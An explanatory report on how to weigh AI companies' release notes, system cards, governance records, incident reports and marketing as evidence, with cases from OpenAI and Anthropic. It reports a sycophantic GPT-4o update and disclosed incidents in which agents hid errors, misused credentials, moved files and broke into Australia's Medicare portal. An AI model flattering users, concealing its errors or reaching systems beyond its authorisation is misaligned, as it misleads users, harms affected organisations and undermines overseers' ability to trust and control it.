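OpenAI also described how it reviewed updates before release. It ran automated tests of ability and behaviour, had experts try the model in conversation, carried out safety tests that could block a launch, and gave the update to a small number of users to compare it with the existing model. It had no release test for sycophancy. The automated results generally looked good and the trial users seemed to like the model, but some of the experts thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive response from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

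The four documents differ greatly in what they supply on the four points:

| Document | Decision locus | Scope | Process | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release note, 25 April | Only "we" | GPT-4o, with no version number | None | Expected benefits |
| Release note, 29 April | Only "we" | The latest GPT-4o update | None | Sycophancy and the rollback |
| First post, 29 April | Only "we" | The same update, in ChatGPT | Reliance on short-term feedback | Sycophancy, the rollback and planned fixes |
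| Second post, 2 May | Only "we" | The same update, with dates for each step | Training changes and four kinds of check | Test results in words, testers' doubts, the launch and its reversal |

Even the fullest account doesn't identify who decided to launch the update. The expert testers could raise doubts, but someone else could overrule them. OpenAI also gave no figures, so readers can't judge how strongly trial users favoured the update or how many testers objected.

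OpenAI's admission in the second post that it had released the model despite its own testers' doubts is more believable because it was embarrassing and, as far as the public knew, unnecessary. That helps offset the fact that OpenAI wrote the post under public criticism, which would normally make it less credible. The explanation of the cause deserves more caution. Altman had blamed "the last couple" of updates, whereas both posts concentrate on the latest one. If the March update had also contributed, going back to the previous version would have removed only part of the problem.

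### How OpenAI documents updates now

In the second post, OpenAI conceded that its release notes had contained too little information. It promised to announce even subtle updates and to explain their known limitations. It also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and would treat behaviour problems as possible reasons to block a launch.

OpenAI now provides far more documentation for a large update. It gave the August 2026 versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna their own system card on the day of release. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), the launch post, explains that the new Sol runs only in ordinary chats, while an older Sol continues to power Work and Codex, the company's tools for longer tasks and programming. Because both versions are in use under the same name, the card labels the new one "August" and the older one "July".

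OpenAI also states which tests it skipped and why. It uses the majority result of three biology tests to help judge whether a model has reached the Critical level. The models scored below the threshold on two, so OpenAI did not run the third, which couldn't have changed the result. It also did not test for AI self-improvement, because it considered Sol's abilities similar to those of the July version.

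The card also reports that Sol did worse than the model it replaced in difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, by a statistically significant margin. Trials with real users had shown no increase in bad responses, so OpenAI released the model and promised to investigate the discrepancy. As in April 2025, OpenAI gave more weight to reassuring results from users than to a warning from another kind of test. This time readers could learn about the conflict on launch day, but still not who had resolved it. The card includes no result for sycophancy.

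Documentation of smaller updates is less consistent. In June 2025, a month after its promise, OpenAI listed known limitations for an update to ChatGPT's voice mode, including rare sounds that resembled advertisements or background music. But an entry from March 2026 is a single sentence saying that GPT-5.3 Instant would use fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…". In October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 to reduce "overly flattering language". The entry, which Releasebot preserves, states precisely which customers would get the update but gives no measure of how flattering the model had been or how much it had improved.

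### Changes to the documents themselves

Developers can also edit old log entries. OpenAI's entry for 29 April 2025 now links to the post of 2 May, so OpenAI must have edited it at least three days after its date, but nothing on the page marks the edit. The added link helps readers, but they can't tell from the page whether anything else changed. Copies of OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* from 17 June and 22 August 2026 differ in the punctuation of one old entry and the wording of another. Neither edit alters the meaning or carries a notice.

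OpenAI seems not to have edited its most embarrassing entry, the note of 25 April 2025. BGR quoted the note within days, and the text on OpenAI's page in 2026 was the same.

The date on an entry may also differ from the date when it appeared. Releasebot shows both the printed date and the date it first detected each entry. OpenAI's log has a notice, dated 23 November 2026, that some GPT-5.6 models would be retired on 23 December. Releasebot first detected this notice on 3 December, although it had detected a newer entry from the same log on 24 November. OpenAI may therefore have added the notice later and backdated it, which would have given readers of the log 20 days' warning instead of 30. Or Releasebot may have missed the notice at first.

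System cards can be better in this respect. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card has a change log, and a passage about automated attacks on the model is labeled "Added August 3, 2026". A reader who cites that passage knows it wasn't part of the card at launch.

Whole documents can disappear or become hard to find. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed hundreds of documents from 16 companies and reports that companies often deprecate documents on their websites or bury important ones several layers deep. The paper mentions this as a difficulty in the search and gives no count, so it doesn't show how common the practice is or whether companies intend to hide anything.

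A public document's format can make it hard to use. Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, Anthropic posted its first framework under that law on a trust portal, a site where companies share compliance documents. The portal displayed the pages as images, and readers could not easily download the document or copy its text. One reader got the underlying PDF by asking Claude to inspect the portal's network traffic, but most people would not think to do that. Without a downloadable file, readers have more trouble searching a framework, quoting it accurately or comparing it with the next version.

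### How to preserve and cite a version

Anyone who relies on one of these documents should save a copy immediately and record the date they saved it. The date is especially important for OpenAI's release notes, because the page gives the time of its last edit in relative terms, such as "2 days ago", and readers of an undated copy can't tell when that was.

A copy held by a third party also helps, because a critic's own file proves little if the company disputes it. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine saves public web pages on request and records the time. Willison complained on 27 March 2025 that the release notes for that month's GPT-4o update were a single tweet, yet OpenAI's log now has several paragraphs under that date. Either he hadn't seen them or OpenAI added them later, and an archived copy might have shown which. Archives often fail to capture interactive sites such as trust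 portals, so a reader may also need to save the PDF or take screenshots.

A file hash is a short code that software calculates from a file's contents, and it can be used to check that a copy hasn't changed. The common SHA-256 method produces 64 characters, and changing one comma in the file produces a completely different code. If two files have the same hash, readers can safely assume they are identical. The hash doesn't show who wrote the file or when it was published, so it is most useful if the person who saved the file also posts the hash publicly before any dispute begins.

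Hashes work less well for web pages, where even an irrelevant change alters the hash. ConductAtlas' *Document monitoring timeline* records an update to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card page on 20 August 2026 that changed only links to other announcements. A reader has to compare the two texts to find out whether a change matters, and software can do this line by line. ConductAtlas publishes such comparisons, with counts of the sentences added, removed and modified.

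A full citation includes the publisher, title, entry or section, printed date, capture date and location of the archived copy, plus the hash if there is a file. For the rollback of GPT-4o, it might begin "OpenAI, Model Release Notes, entry dated 29 April 2025, captured 22 August 2026". Readers need the capture date because the entry may have looked different in April 2025.

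## What do governance records and incident reports show?

OpenAI's fullest explanation of the GPT-4o update did not identify who decided to launch it. Governance records are the best evidence on such questions because they create authority, whereas most other documents only describe it. For example, a committee has the power to stop a release if the company's charter grants it, but a system card's statement that the committee has this power could be wrong.

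Evidence that the committee has used its power has to come from minutes, testimony or, when something has gone wrong, an incident report.

### Ranking governance records

The certificate of incorporation, often called the charter, is the founding document of an American company. In Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are both incorporated, it overrides the bylaws, the company's internal rules. An organisation chart has no legal force. The table ranks the main records roughly from strongest to weakest.

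| Record | Legal effect | Can the public normally see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate of incorporation | Creates the company, its classes of shares and their votes | Yes, from the state for a fee |
| Bylaws | Set rules for directors, officers and meetings | Mainly at listed companies |
| Trust agreement | Binds the trustees | Rarely |
| Securities filing | Creates no authority, but investors can sue if it misleads them | Yes |
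| Agreement with an attorney general | Binds the company and the state | Often |
| Committee mandate | Delegates power from the board, which can usually take it back | Sometimes, mainly at listed companies |
| Minutes | Record how a body used its power | Rarely |
| Organisation chart | None | Rarely |

A record's legal force is a poor guide to how much a reader can learn from it. Minutes, for example, are near the bottom of the table, but they are the only records in it that routinely show how people voted.

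Outsiders see few governance records while a company is privately owned. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a business whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Unlike a nonprofit, it doesn't have to file public documents with the tax authorities every year (Willison, 2026). Willison found copies of its certificates, which Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch had obtained from Delaware. In the 2021 version, Anthropic's stated purpose was to develop AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions refer to humanity's "long term benefit".

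A company that sells shares to the public has to disclose much more. Alphabet, Google's parent, posts its charter on its website. But the disclosure may come late. Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft of its share prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in June 2026, and the public saw the terms only in October.

Most other records surface because someone forces a company to produce them. In a lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and investigators often have similar powers. Delaware law also lets shareholders inspect minutes if they can show a proper purpose. Sometimes a public record reveals that a private one exists. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous blog post, points out that Anthropic's certificate mentions a "Voting Agreement", apparently with the trust that elects most of its directors. The agreement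 was not public, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it limited the trust's choices.

### Who controls Anthropic?

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and became a listed company on 19 November. According to the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes a majority of the directors through a special share called Class T. Anthropic intends the trust to be an independent body of financially disinterested trustees. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) puts the majority at four of the seven directors.

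A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds the only Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the other three directors. As long as the founders agree, public shareholders can't outvote them on these matters, however many shares they buy. If most of the founders can't agree, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the public's (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

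Founder control ends once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the holding company for 90 days. Selling or donating shares doesn't end it. Lichtenberg calculates that the founders could give away 98% of their stock and still keep control. After the Class F share disappears, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* Shareholders would then need more than one year to replace all the directors they elect.

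The trust can fill four of the seven board seats, but only three of them freely. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage, explains that the fourth seat, on which the trust's majority depends, belongs to a "designated" director. If the trust wants to appoint that director, or remove them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the question to a vote of employees. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on that committee. KSL reports that Anthropic could put her there only because it used an exemption from Nasdaq's rules on independent committees. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the filing, includes among its top ten conclusions that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

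The trust had already lost its majority because of a vacancy. Jay Kreps, a director, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty when Anthropic filed, so the trust had elected three of the six sitting directors. According to loops, the chief executive (Dario Amodei, another founder) generally broke ties under the certificate in force before the listing. The trust was partly responsible for lacking a majority, because it could have filled the seat.

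It is harder to establish how the trust itself can be changed. The Class T share has no expiry date, and Stokel-Walker reports that any change to the structure needs substantial agreement from several parties. But Anthropic also planned for the share to possibly go away, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Under the September 2026 certificate, the share could become ordinary stock only with the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of shareholder. Any way of dissolving the trust without its consent, loops inferred, must be in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time. A reader would need both that agreement and the charter to judge how durable the trust is.

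The filing also doesn't make clear who decides whether to release a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. In October, its members were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Only the committee's mandate would show whether it can stop a launch.

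Anthropic has a strong reason to be accurate in the filing because investors can sue over misleading statements. But the SEC did not vouch for the filing's accuracy, and the October version carried a warning that its contents were incomplete and might change. Where the prospectus and the certificate differ, the certificate determines who has the power.

### What Anthropic had said about the trust before

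Anthropic had publicly described the trust's basic design for years. Its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five trustees who hold a special class of stock. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains the same design as a way to commit the company to safety while making profits for investors. The 2026 filing is consistent with both on the central point, that the trust elects most of the board.

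The earlier accounts were much vaguer about how the trust could lose its power. Anthropic wrote that "failsafe" provisions allowed changes without the trustees' consent if "sufficiently large supermajorities" of stockholders agreed, but gave no figures. A critical post, *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, collected these statements. It also quoted an explanation that certain long-standing stockholders could enforce the trust agreement, but its author said they did not know what this meant.

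*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a follow-up post from 2024, reports that copies of the charter from Delaware contained the missing voting thresholds, which filled part of the gap. The author was still concerned, but slightly reassured that the documents contained nothing worse. Anyone could have made the same check for a small fee.

The founders' 50.1% share, if it counts in a supermajority vote, affects who could change the trust. If a change required 75% of all votes, for example, outside investors could not pass it without the founders, and the founders would need about half of the other votes. A reader who relied on the older web page would have worried mainly about investors overruling the trust, but the founders now matter more.

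Anthropic's description of the trustees' intended expertise can also be easily compared with their backgrounds. The filing lists AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. In October the trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist who advises the US government on national security. A fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz concluded that the trust looked like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

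### Who can stop a release at OpenAI?

OpenAI's records are clearer about releases. In October 2025 the company converted its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the change after OpenAI made a series of commitments.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the signed text of OpenAI's commitments. The nonprofit appoints and can remove the corporation's directors. On safety and security questions, these directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not what shareholders stand to gain. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require precautions "up to and including halting the release of models", even when a model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The Delaware Department of Justice's press release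 *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists largely the same commitments.

Under the Preparedness Framework, Altman, as chief executive, or someone he designates ordinarily decides whether to release a model. The committee can still stop a launch. Someone who read only the framework could miss that power, because OpenAI wrote the framework before the restructuring and had not added the new terms by September 2026.

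The California agreement is enforceable in the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither side can end it alone. But the attorney general relied "expressly and solely" on information that OpenAI said was accurate. The agreement is therefore excellent evidence of what OpenAI promised, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI's information about itself was true.

Some of the committee's powers depend on documents that OpenAI has not published. The agreement refers to a board resolution of 15 September 2024 that gave the committee its authority, and to a contract that was to give it the right to approve safety and security decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not explained which decisions count as "safety and security". If the company interprets the phrase narrowly, that right may cover very few decisions.

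Small differences in wording also matter. OpenAI had a year to ensure that a second director, besides the committee's chair, served only on the nonprofit's board. In September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano to that board, with the right to observe the corporation's board but not to vote. This fits the Delaware press release, which requires two such directors. The California text, however, refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director". If "current" meant someone already on the board in October 2025, Christiano would not qualify. The requirement was probably meant to provide a second independent voice, which his appointment does.

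Not For Private Gain checked 20 commitments in September 2026, shortly before that appointment. It rated OpenAI "compliant" on five and "presumed compliant" on eight, in most cases only because it had found no sign of a breach. For example, there is no public information about how often OpenAI meets with the attorneys general or what the meetings cover.

Formal authority can also be weaker in practice than on paper. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and four days later he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. A charter from that week would have correctly identified who could dismiss the chief executive, but a reader could not have predicted from it that the dismissal would be reversed.

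### Testimony, exhibits and allegations

The best public evidence that OpenAI's safety committee has used its power is the testimony of its chair, Zico Kolter, in *Musk v. Altman* on 12 May 2026. In the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, he said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He also said that requests for more data had delayed models many other times, and that nobody had pushed back.

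Kolter was under oath and opposing lawyers could question him, so his answer deserves more weight than the same words in a press release. The critics accepted it as proof that the committee could exercise its authority. Still, he was describing his own committee's work, and "requested" is weaker than "required". He may have meant polite orders, or requests that the company was free to refuse. The minutes could show which he meant, which models were involved, and the reasons for the requests.

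A complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit, is much weaker evidence than testimony. It sets out what one party hopes to prove, and although lawyers must have some basis for what they allege, they write it to win the case. When California alleged in November that OpenAI had broken its "own internal policies", the complaint proved only that the state had made the accusation.

A court exhibit is a document or object that a party submits as evidence. It may be the company's own email, policy or minutes, written before anyone expected a dispute. If a judge admits it at trial, the other side has had a chance to challenge whether it is genuine. A document attached to a complaint is also called an exhibit, but usually nobody has tested whether it is genuine yet. A complaint may also quote a genuine email selectively, so a careful reader looks for the whole email.

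An executive's email predicting that the board would approve a launch is good evidence of what the executive expected. Even if the email is admitted as an exhibit, the board's minutes would be better evidence of what the board did. Anyone who cites court papers should therefore state whether the source is an allegation, an exhibit, testimony or a judge's finding.

### What an incident report needs

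Companies write most governance records before anything has gone wrong. An incident report records outcomes, and it is useful only if the company states when it found the problem, when it reported it, which systems were affected, the cause, what it decided to do, and the remedy.

Readers can separate two kinds of failure if they know when an incident began, when the company discovered it, and when the company reported it. A long delay before discovery suggests poor monitoring, while a long delay between discovery and the report suggests reluctance to disclose, or at least a slow process. Readers can't tell these apart if the company gives only the dates of the incident and of publication.

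An incident report can easily leave out a decision that may embarrass particular people. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, which Not For Private Gain quotes, staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". Without this detail, a report would describe a technical failure but omit a missed chance to prevent it.

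Readers also need to know what the company did in response, so they can judge whether the same thing could happen again. A statement like "We have strengthened our safeguards" is too vague for this. A company could withhold the technical details of a weakness and still state what kind of control it added, on which systems, and whether it has tested the control since.

### OpenAI's 19 published cases

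OpenAI began regular disclosures on 16 September 2026 with six incidents. They were the first disclosed under a new framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The company was also introducing a process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The incidents involved unreleased models during training and evaluation. They included hiding errors, misusing credentials and moving files online (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*).

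OpenAI disclosed four more incidents on 16 October, involving financial, medical and government data. This brought the total to 19, most of them from May or June. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI rated two of the four "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months afterwards. "Critical" here describes how serious an incident was, whereas in the Preparedness Framework it describes what a model can do.

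Ten days earlier, Altman had said that more disclosures were coming but that none would be as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*). The two "critical" ratings don't prove him wrong, since at least one earlier incident may have been worse. To check his claim, a reader would need OpenAI's severity scale and its rating for every case.

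The 19 cases are strong evidence that OpenAI had repeated trouble controlling its agents, because they are unflattering to the company, but they are weak evidence of how often such failures happen. Nineteen incidents would be alarming in a thousand long agent runs and perhaps less so in a hundred million, though even one can be serious. OpenAI also decided what counted as an incident and when to publish it.

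The cluster of cases in May and June may have arisen because OpenAI's agents misbehaved unusually often in those months, or because the company searched the records from those months more thoroughly after the Hugging Face break-in. If more thorough searching explains the cluster, similar searches of other months would turn up more cases. OpenAI could help readers decide between these explanations by stating which periods and systems it had reviewed, including any reviews that found nothing.

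### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It accessed public and non-public files, according to the government's account in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). The government learned of the breach only in September. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been compromised.

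Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told Altman he was disappointed by the slow disclosure. He said it had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The delay was about three months, but how much of it was avoidable depends on when OpenAI found out. If OpenAI knew in June, it left a government uninformed for all that time. If it discovered the breach in September, it reported quickly, but its monitoring had missed an intrusion into a government system.

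The Australian account comes from the owner of the affected system, which could check its own records to see what the agent had reached. It can therefore corroborate this point in a way no OpenAI document could. The government is less reliable on who was to blame, because its own staff had apparently also failed to recognise the intrusion for months, which gave it a reason to emphasise the company's delay.

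Internal messages help with this problem. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses government emails and texts to reconstruct who knew what and when, and finds "delays and worries in Canberra". Officials wrote those messages while they were dealing with the breach, so the messages are better evidence of its timing than later speeches. They also show why a single "date reported" may be too simple, since a company may tell a security agency on one day, the agency may tell the minister on another, and the public may hear later still.

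Australians depend mostly on OpenAI for information about the cause, the decision and the remedy. Australians' own records can show that an agent got in and which files it opened, but not what task OpenAI had given it, why nobody at the company intervened, or whether the same agent was running elsewhere.

### Does a longer list mean worse conduct?

The number of incidents a developer has published depends on how many happened, what share the company detected, and what share of those it disclosed, so ranking developers by this number can be misleading. Suppose one developer has 40 incidents, detects 30 and publishes 20, while another has 100, detects 20 and publishes 2. The first developer's list is ten times as long, even though the second had more than twice as many incidents and missed most of them.

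A growing list may therefore mean that a company has become more candid or better at detecting incidents. OpenAI's new reporting process makes this plausible, since incidents that staff once mentioned only to a colleague might now enter a formal system. Not For Private Gain notes that models from Anthropic and Meta had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, although it considers OpenAI's case arguably the most serious. A developer with no published incidents may have excellent controls, or it may not have looked for incidents.

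But disclosing an incident doesn't make it less serious. The Medicare breach would have been just as bad if OpenAI had reported it the next morning. Disclosure can also be less voluntary than it appears. When a victim already knows about an attack, or a journalist is about to report it, a company gains little by staying silent and may gain credit by publishing first.

The order of events is therefore more informative than the number of incidents. If a company finds an incident itself and publishes it before anyone outside knows, that is good evidence of candour. If the victim publishes first, the company's later report may still be accurate, but it is weaker evidence of candour. It would be worse still if outsiders uncovered an incident that the company had known about but left off its list, because other incidents might be missing too.

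The time between an incident and its discovery can also show whether a company is improving. If OpenAI took three months to find incidents from June but only three days to find those from November, its monitoring would probably have improved, even if it recorded more incidents from November.

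## Why do press releases and marketing material fail as evidence?

A company benefits when readers believe its marketing, so it has a reason to make favorable claims even if they are untrue. It has little reason to invent an embarrassing incident and publish it. Marketing may still be accurate, but readers need other evidence to know when it is.

### What launch posts leave out

A launch post can count as evidence despite its commercial purpose, since company employees write system cards too, but that purpose affects how staff present facts. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that it believed its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. Customers may find this reassuring, but it also implies that the models behind the break-in were running without those safeguards.

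Marketing staff also choose which facts to include. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the launch post of 9 November, opens with what the models achieved before release. They solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, designed three working electronic devices, and in 30 hours rewrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check. These results are remarkable and specialists can check them, but readers can't tell from the list how often the models succeed, such as whether they attempted three open problems or 300 to solve those two.

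Companies choose their benchmarks too. Eight days later, OpenAI published *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the launch post for its next models. According to the summary in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), OpenAI put Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. That test is not among the 14 benchmarks on Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. The page does include a benchmark on which Fable 5.2 trails a competitor. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Anthropic gives Fable 5.2 a score of 51.4% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 53.9%.

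The scope of a claim may appear only in small print. Anthropic lists scores of 76.3% for its own model and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber on a cybersecurity test called CyScenarioBench. According to a footnote, the two labs' scores come from different tasks, so they aren't directly comparable. The 76.3% is in the Fable 5.2 column, but it is the score for Mythos 5.2, which only approved customers can use. Anthropic labels the score correctly, but a hurried reader could credit Fable with an ability that its buyers don't get.

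Press releases and marketing material usually don't identify who makes the decisions. Anthropic writes on the product page that it tests its models extensively "to ensure they meet Anthropic's standards for safety, security, and reliability". Anthropic doesn't identify the standards there, or say who decides whether a model meets them and what happens if it doesn't. The next sentence is more useful because it refers readers to the system card.

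Companies also have little reason to correct marketing that goes out of date. Anthropic writes on its product page that Fable 5.2 "sets a new bar in coding and the sciences". It reports a score of 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research, compared with 68.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But Newsroom America reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 9 points on that test, which would put the newer model at about 77% if both companies measured the older one in the same way. Anthropic's claim was probably true on launch day, but its page still compares Fable 5.2 with the older model. By contrast, OpenAI keeps change logs for its system cards, including the one for GPT-6.2.

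### The same ability in a launch post and a system card

Anthropic describes Fable 5.2's scientific ability very differently in its marketing and its system card. On the product page, Anthropic writes that the model can invent new methods for difficult physics calculations and "questions and verifies its own work".

The system card, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, includes an exercise from Anthropic's assessment of biological risk. People used Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model, on two research scenarios, one of them about viruses that infect bacteria. In the virus scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed, and graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days.

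No report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing barely relevant papers and treating minor variations on existing work as new. It concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

The two accounts are compatible, because a model can solve hard problems in physics and still misjudge novelty in biology. For a laboratory deciding whether to trust the model's research ideas, the card's description of how the model tends to go wrong is much more useful than the launch post's examples of its best work. The card is incomplete too, and Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to clarify what higher score would have put the model over the next risk threshold.

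### Puffery

Under American law, a company normally can't be liable for false advertising over puffery, which is praise too vague to be false. In *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's* (2000), a federal appeals court defined puffery as boasting "upon which no reasonable buyer would be justified in relying", or a claim of superiority so vague that it can only be an opinion.

Pizza Hut sued Papa John's over the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." The court held that the slogan alone was puffery. But Papa John's had also run ads comparing its sauce and dough with its competitors', and the court decided that those ads turned the slogan into a misleading claim of fact. Papa John's won anyway, because Pizza Hut hadn't shown that the claim affected what people bought.

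Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, quotes launch materials in which OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra "the world's best computer use model". On part of OSWorld 2.1, a test of computer use, Anthropic reports scores of 79.5% for Astra and 83.5% for its own Fable 5.1, an earlier release. These scores don't refute OpenAI's claim, because it names no test. OpenAI could point to a different benchmark, or object that the figures come from a competitor.

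According to Newsroom America, OpenAI also considers GPT-6.2 Astra better for scientists than any other model. This is an opinion, but OpenAI supported it with a record score on Terminal-Bench-Science. By the reasoning in the pizza case, a court might read the opinion and the score together as a claim of fact. Readers can set the opinion aside and check the score themselves.

Courts have also applied the puffery doctrine to statements about managing risk. In *ECA v. JP Morgan Chase* (2009), shareholders sued the bank over its dealings with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. The bank had described its risk management as "highly disciplined", and the appeals court ruled that this was too general for a reasonable investor to rely on. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), the same court treated general statements about compliance as puffery even though some were in the company's code of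 ethics. A company that uses the word "rigorous" in its safety policy might likewise argue in court that nobody should have relied on it.

### When regulators act on false AI claims

Marketing becomes legally risky when a company makes a claim that can be false. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for objective claims before making them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) acts against companies that mislead investors. The table lists some cases that companies settled.

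| Company and agency | Claim | What the agency found or alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, SEC, March 2024 | Its AI used clients' data to choose investments | It had no such capability | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions, SEC, March 2024 | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false | $175,000 penalty |
| DoNotPay, FTC, September 2024 | It offered "the world's first robot lawyer" | It had not tested whether the service performed like a human lawyer | $193,000 payment |
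| Presto Automation, SEC, January 2025 | Its voice system removed the need for people to take drive-through orders | Most orders needed human help | Order without a fine |
| Workado, FTC, April 2025 | Its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate | It was 53% accurate on general text in an independent test | Order against unsupported claims |

Workado's claim was the easiest to disprove because it contained a number. The FTC treated DoNotPay's "robot lawyer" as a claim about how well the service worked, although the phrase sounds more like puffery. The type of document made little difference, since the SEC found Delphia's false statements in its regulatory filings as well as in a press release and on its website.

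These cases are limited as precedents for frontier AI. None of the five companies was a frontier developer, and the agencies mostly had to establish whether a product did what the company claimed. It would be much harder to prove that a developer lied when it called its safeguards adequate, because experts disagree about what is adequate. California's SB 53 goes further in one respect by specifically prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

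Delphia and Global Predictions also settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. A settlement is good evidence of what an agency concluded and what the company agreed to do, but no court has tested the findings at trial.

### The FTC's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC is now looking at much larger companies. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic while they faced scrutiny over previously undisclosed security incidents. Two weeks later Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the FTC had subpoenaed both companies. CBS News, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, reported that the agency had confirmed the subpoenas.

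Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) separates what Curi reported as fact from what came from an unnamed source. According to that source, each demand is more than 50 pages long and asks for marketing materials as well as documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. For a consumer protection agency, marketing is primary evidence of what a company told its customers. Internal incident records could show whether those claims were true, but outsiders usually have only the marketing.

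The subpoenas are part of an inquiry, and the FTC has not found, and may never find, that either company deceived anyone. The agency began investigating in 2023 whether ChatGPT had led OpenAI to break consumer protection law, and Claims Journal (2025) described that inquiry as still open. OpenAI responded to the new subpoena by saying it would "engage constructively with the FTC" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). This statement is evidence only of how OpenAI wanted to appear.

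### The case for admitting company posts

Some careful researchers do accept promotional text as evidence. When Wang and colleagues checked whether companies had kept their promises to the White House, they accepted press releases and blog posts but excluded leaks and news reports.

The best argument for admitting company posts as evidence is that they sometimes contain facts the company has published nowhere else. OpenAI used one post to explain why its GPT-4o update had become sycophantic and another to report its two-week pause in training. A reader who excluded every post on a company's news page would know less about both events and be no better protected against misleading claims.

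Promotional text can count as evidence in four situations. The simplest is when the question is whether, or when, a company made a claim.

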